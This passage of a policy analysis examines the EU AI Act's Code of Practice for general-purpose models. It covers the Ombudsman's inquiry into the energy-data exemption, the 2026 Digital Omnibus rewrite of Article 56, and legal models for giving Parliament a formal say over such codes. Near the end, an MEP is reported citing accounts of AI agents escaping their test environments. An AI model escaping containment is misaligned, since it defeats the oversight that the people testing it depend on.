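The Ombudsman can require EU institutions to supply information and can inspect their files. She can propose a solution, make recommendations and report to Parliament, which elects her. But she cannot annul a decision, change the Code or order the Commission to do so. Her findings are not legally binding, as MLex noted when reporting on a case about the Commission's refusal to release a report on the social network X.

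Institutions still often follow her advice. In 2025 they accepted 89% of the solutions she proposed during inquiries and 78% of the improvements she suggested at the end, according to the European Ombudsman. These figures cover all kinds of cases, many of them about access to documents or failures to reply, so they are a poor guide to how the Commission will respond to advice about its reading of a major law.

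Anjinho announced on 8 October 2026 that she had closed the inquiry. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026) says she "encouraged" the Commission, which leaves it free to decide whether and how to act. By then, more than 14 months had passed since Lagodinsky's letter, and the Commission's power to fine providers had already taken effect. Lagodinsky had obtained the inquiry through a right that any EU citizen or resident has. Being an MEP may have brought his complaint more attention, but it gave him no additional power over the outcome.

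The Commission has meanwhile started work on how to measure AI's energy use. Digital Watch's *Consultation opens on measuring AI energy consumption and emissions in the EU* describes a study intended to produce a measurement framework for the Act's energy goals and help design a possible energy and emissions label for AI. Better methods would make it harder for a provider to claim that it lacks the information, but the form would still contain the exemption. The AI Office has committed to reviewing the Code at least every two years, so it will have a chance to remove the exemption by the summer of 2027.

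## The 2026 amendment and the forms a formal say could take

Parliament soon had a chance to give itself a role. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a bill to simplify the AI Act and postpone some of its duties, and the bill reopened Article 56. Parliament's two rapporteurs were Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right MEP, and McNamara, who that July had joined the MEPs asking why nobody had consulted Parliament about the Code's late changes. The bill needed Parliament's approval to become law, so MEPs could have demanded a right of consultation on future codes in return, but they did not ask for one.

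### What the amendment changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) rewrote paragraph 6 of Article 56. The AI Office and the AI Board used to assess jointly whether a code covered the Act's obligations. The Commission now makes that assessment, "taking utmost account of the opinion of the Board". Replacing the AI Office with the Commission matters little, because the Act already defined the AI Office as a function of the Commission, as the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The change matters more for the Board, which still helps to monitor how codes work but now only advises on whether they are adequate. The Commission can therefore accept a code that the Board considers inadequate. The amended paragraph still gives Parliament no role.

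The new paragraph also omits the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act. According to Recital 41, the legislature removed this power because codes have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption of compliance, so formal approval isn't strictly necessary. The recital also states that providers should be able to rely on a code assessed as adequate, which supports the Commission's earlier reading of the word "approved" in Article 53.

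This removed the remedy that Lagodinsky had suggested in the energy dispute. Parliament also lost the only stage at which it could have objected to a code, even weakly. It lost the possibility of a binding approval that it could have challenged in court as well. The Commission can still write common rules by implementing act if it finds a code inadequate.

The European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a table that negotiators used in May 2026, sets the Commission's proposal, Parliament's and the Council's positions, and the final deal side by side. The Commission announced in a recital that it was removing the approval power, but its amendment replaced only the first subparagraph of Article 56(6), leaving the power in the second intact. Parliament's position made the same mistake. The Council's version replaced the whole paragraph and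 became law. The Council also supplied the argument about limited legal effect.

Parliament did propose one change to the paragraph. It wanted the Commission to take account of the opinion of the Board "and other relevant competent authorities", which would have brought in more regulators but not Parliament. The final deal left out the phrase. Parliament also asked that the Commission be required, not just allowed, to assess codes for labelling AI-generated content, and the final law includes that requirement. So MEPs had looked closely at the rules on codes but had not sought a role for themselves.

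Agence Europe's *Revision of AI Act* described the rapporteurs' first draft as making only minor amendments to the Commission's text. Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 26 March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions (European Parliament, 2026). Its resolution of 16 June, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (European Parliament, 2026), replaced that position with the text agreed with the Council. The resolution passed by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Parliament's press service.

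Time pressure may explain some of this restraint. The amending regulation entered into force only six days before 2 August 2026, when the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems would otherwise have started to apply. A dispute over Parliament's powers could have delayed the amendment.

Yet the same regulation gave Parliament new vetoes elsewhere. The Commission must use delegated acts, which Parliament can block, to limit some duties for high-risk systems already covered by equivalent product rules, to write AI requirements into the EU's machinery law, and to change the list of codes that describe which types of AI system a testing body may assess. The first of these powers appears only in the final deal, so the negotiators were still adding vetoes at a late stage. Parliament can now block changes to an administrative list of codes, but it has no veto over the Code of Practice, which interprets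 the duties of the largest AI companies.

The Commission and the Board meanwhile cleared a second code, on marking and labelling AI-generated content. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board adopted Code of Practice* (2026), it was adopted on 9 July 2026, after the Commission gave an opinion and the Board assessed its adequacy. Parliament had no formal part in that decision either.

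### Legal models for a formal say

EU law already contains several ways of involving Parliament in detailed rules, and the co-legislators could adapt any of them to the Code.

| Form | Legal model | Time allowed | Can Parliament stop the text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory consultation | Treaty articles under which the Council must consult Parliament | Varies | No |
| Scrutiny of an implementing act | Regulation 182/2011, Article 11 | Until the Commission adopts the act | No |
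| Objection to a harmonised standard | Regulation 1025/2012, Article 11 | No fixed limit | No, the Commission decides |
| Objection to a co-regulation agreement | 2003 agreement on better law-making, replaced in 2016 | Two months | Yes, where the law in question allowed it |
| Veto over a delegated act | Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU; AI Act, Article 97 | Three months, plus a possible three more | Yes |
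| Amending the AI Act | Ordinary legislative procedure | No fixed limit | Yes, Parliament and the Council must agree |

**Consultation** would require the Commission to wait for Parliament's opinion but not to follow it. The duty to wait is legally enforceable. In 1980 the Court of Justice annulled a Council regulation on the sweetener isoglucose because the Council had adopted it without Parliament's opinion, which the treaty required. If the Commission had had to consult Parliament on the third draft of the Code, the whole Parliament could have voted on the objections to the risk lists that eight negotiators put in a letter. The chairs revised the lists anyway, so a vote might not have changed much. Consultation would have helped more in July 2025, when MEPs were protesting about late changes to a text that companies had reportedly already seen.

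A modest form of say could follow the rules on delegated acts. Under recital 45 of the 2026 regulation, the Commission sends its papers to Parliament and the Council at the same time as to national experts, and both institutions can send their own experts to its preparatory meetings. Applying the same rule to codes would have given Parliament the access that the Board had during the drafting.

**Scrutiny of implementing acts** would first require the co-legislators to restore the power they have just deleted. If Parliament then used its weak right to object, the Commission would have to say whether it would keep, amend or withdraw the draft. The Commission could have answered an objection to the risk lists by saying that the Act itself ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities. Parliament has used this right to object to dozens of draft authorisations of genetically modified crops, and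 the Commission has gone on approving them.

**The procedure for objecting to a harmonised standard** matches the disputes over the Code more closely. Parliament or a member state can object that a standard does not entirely satisfy the legal requirements it is meant to cover, and must give the Commission a detailed explanation. The Commission then consults experts and decides whether to publish, restrict or withdraw the standard's reference in the Official Journal. Companies get the presumption of compliance only for what the published reference covers.

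A similar procedure for the Code would have let Parliament argue in 2025 that the risk lists did not cover the Act's definition of systemic risk. The Commission might well have disagreed, but it would have had to decide on that point, and it could have accepted the rest of the Code. That would have been especially useful for the energy exemption, where the Commission maintained that it could judge only the Code as a whole.

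As the law stands, Parliament will be able to object to the standard that eventually replaces the Code, but it can't object to the Code itself. The 2026 regulation still relies on Regulation 1025/2012 for new standards, so the objection procedure remains in use. Recital 41 suggests that the difference is justified because a standard creates a presumption of compliance and a code does not. In practice, their effects differ less because of how the Commission supervises signatories. The Commission has not requested a standard for GPAI models, so Parliament's right to object to one is so far theoretical.

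The 2003 agreement between Parliament, the Council and the Commission covered co-regulation, where a law sets the objectives and private parties work out the practical arrangements. It allowed such a law to give Parliament and the Council two months after receiving a draft arrangement to suggest amendments or object to its entry into force. The agreement also ruled out co-regulation where fundamental rights or important political options were at stake. MEPs could have used that rule to argue that a code should not decide whether companies must assess the risk of discrimination. The 2016 agreement that replaced it contains no objection period, but Parliament and the Council could still write one into the AI Act.

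**A veto** modelled on the one for delegated acts would give Parliament the most power over a finished code. Parliament can block a delegated act but can't amend it. Blocking one requires the votes of a majority of all MEPs, currently 361 of 720, however many attend. In March 2025 the threat of a veto might have persuaded the Commission and the chairs to move fundamental rights onto the mandatory list, because they needed a code by August. By July the chairs had revised the lists and the leading MEPs welcomed the result, so a majority against it seems unlikely.

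A veto would also need a new fallback procedure. If Parliament blocked the Code and the Commission then wrote common rules by implementing act, member states would vote on those rules in committee and Parliament would have only its weak right of scrutiny. MEPs could therefore have less influence over the replacement than over the Code they had rejected.

**Amending the Act** would settle a dispute most firmly. Parliament and the Council could add an annex listing the risks that every provider of a model with systemic risk must assess, including discrimination and threats to democratic processes. The list would bind even companies that refuse to sign the Code, such as Meta. The 2026 regulation shows that the legislature can move quickly. It added a ban on AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and it took about eight months from proposal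 to publication. But reopening the Act lets others propose changes too, and an annex is harder to update than a code when new risks appear.

### What an objection period would have cost

The Act gives Parliament three months to object to delegated acts. If the same had applied to the Code, and the chairs had met the legal deadline of 2 May 2025, the period would have ended on 2 August, the day the obligations for GPAI models began. The chairs published the Code on 10 July, so the period would have ended on 10 October, more than two months after the obligations began.

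| Length of the objection period | Starting on 2 May 2025 | Starting on 10 July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Two months | 2 July 2025 | 10 September 2025 |
| Three months | 2 August 2025 | 10 October 2025 |
| Three months, extended by three | 2 November 2025 | 10 January 2026 |

A three-month veto would have fitted the Act's timetable exactly if the drafting had not been delayed. Given the actual publication date, it would have left providers with legal obligations for 69 days without a code they could rely on. A two-month period would have been awkward because Parliament held no plenary session between 10 July and 8 September.

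A 69-day gap would have done limited harm. Providers would have faced uncertainty, but the Commission could not fine them until August 2026. Parliament could also have shortened the wait by announcing early that it would not object, as it can with delegated acts. An extension into January would have been harder to justify, especially given its effect on smaller companies without the staff to devise their own way of showing compliance. Consulting Parliament during the drafting, or keeping the Code in use while Parliament decided whether to object, would have avoided the problem.

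### The case for a formal say

Supporters of a formal say can argue that the Code settles questions that are not purely technical. The chairs decided which risks every provider must assess and how much companies should tell the public, and both decisions required weighing fundamental rights against costs to business. Opponents can reply that the Act still defines the obligations and that a court would apply the Act. But few of these questions will reach a court if the Commission treats compliance with the Code as sufficient.

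Governments also have a channel that Parliament lacks. This has a basis in the treaties, which let member states control the Commission's implementing powers because national authorities normally carry out EU law. That reason is weaker for GPAI models, since the Commission has exclusive power to supervise them, as recital 31 of the 2026 regulation confirms. The amendment has somewhat reduced the imbalance between governments and Parliament, but it did so by weakening the Board's role in the assessment, which leaves the Commission with fewer checks than before.

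The people who wrote the Code do not answer to voters, and in June 2025 campaigners complained that consultants working on it for the Commission had conflicts of interest. The chairs were independent experts, however, and the Commission that appointed them does answer to Parliament, which can dismiss it by a vote of censure. But censure is far too drastic a response to a disputed paragraph in a code. A vote on the final text would not solve the problem of conflicts of interest either, because MEPs would be judging the text without knowing who had influenced it, so published declarations of interest would help more.

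### The case against

The Commission and the Council can fairly answer that the legislature chose this design twice. Parliament accepted Article 56 in 2024 without a role for itself. In 2026, after a year of complaints about the Code, it accepted a version that gave it slightly less. MEPs had other priorities that spring, and a vote on a long bill doesn't show what they thought of one paragraph. But it is hard to argue that the Commission has shut Parliament out when Parliament could have vetoed the new version and did not use that power to ask for more.

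The Code is also voluntary and technical, so companies might not sign a text that MEPs had bargained over line by line. This is a good argument against letting Parliament amend the Code, but a weaker one against consulting Parliament, because experts would still do the drafting.

A parliamentary vote would also give lobbyists another target. But companies already had separate workshops with the chairs. Because MEPs must publish their meetings with lobbyists, moving part of the argument into Parliament could make the influence easier to see, even if it increased lobbying.

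A formal say would not necessarily make the Code stricter, because it would belong to Parliament's majority, and the negotiators who signed the March 2025 letter spoke only for themselves. Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, reported that MEPs debating the global governance of AI on 22 October 2026 broadly supported international cooperation but disagreed sharply about regulation in Europe. Kokalari accused the Greens and Socialists of living on a "different planet" for demanding more rules while European developers fell behind American and Chinese competitors. Lagodinsky answered that reports of AI agents escaping their test environments were a reason to strengthen safeguards.

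The division does not simply follow party lines. Voss, who belongs to the same centre-right group as Kokalari, called for international inspections modelled on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, with mandatory testing before AI systems reach the market. McNamara, Kokalari's co-rapporteur on the omnibus, focused on the need to talk to China and the United States. The debate was not about the Code, so it is only a rough guide to how MEPs would vote on it. Still, if the MEPs who protested in 2025 helped to win Parliament a veto, a majority that shared Kokalari's priorities could use it against their wishes to demand a lighter Code.

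Such a vote would still be legitimate, since an elected majority is entitled to prefer lighter rules. But the possibility of one affects which form of say the critics of 2025 should want. MEPs can use a veto for any political reason. If Parliament could object only that a code fails to cover the Act's obligations, as it can with standards, a majority that merely found the Code too strict would have no grounds to object.
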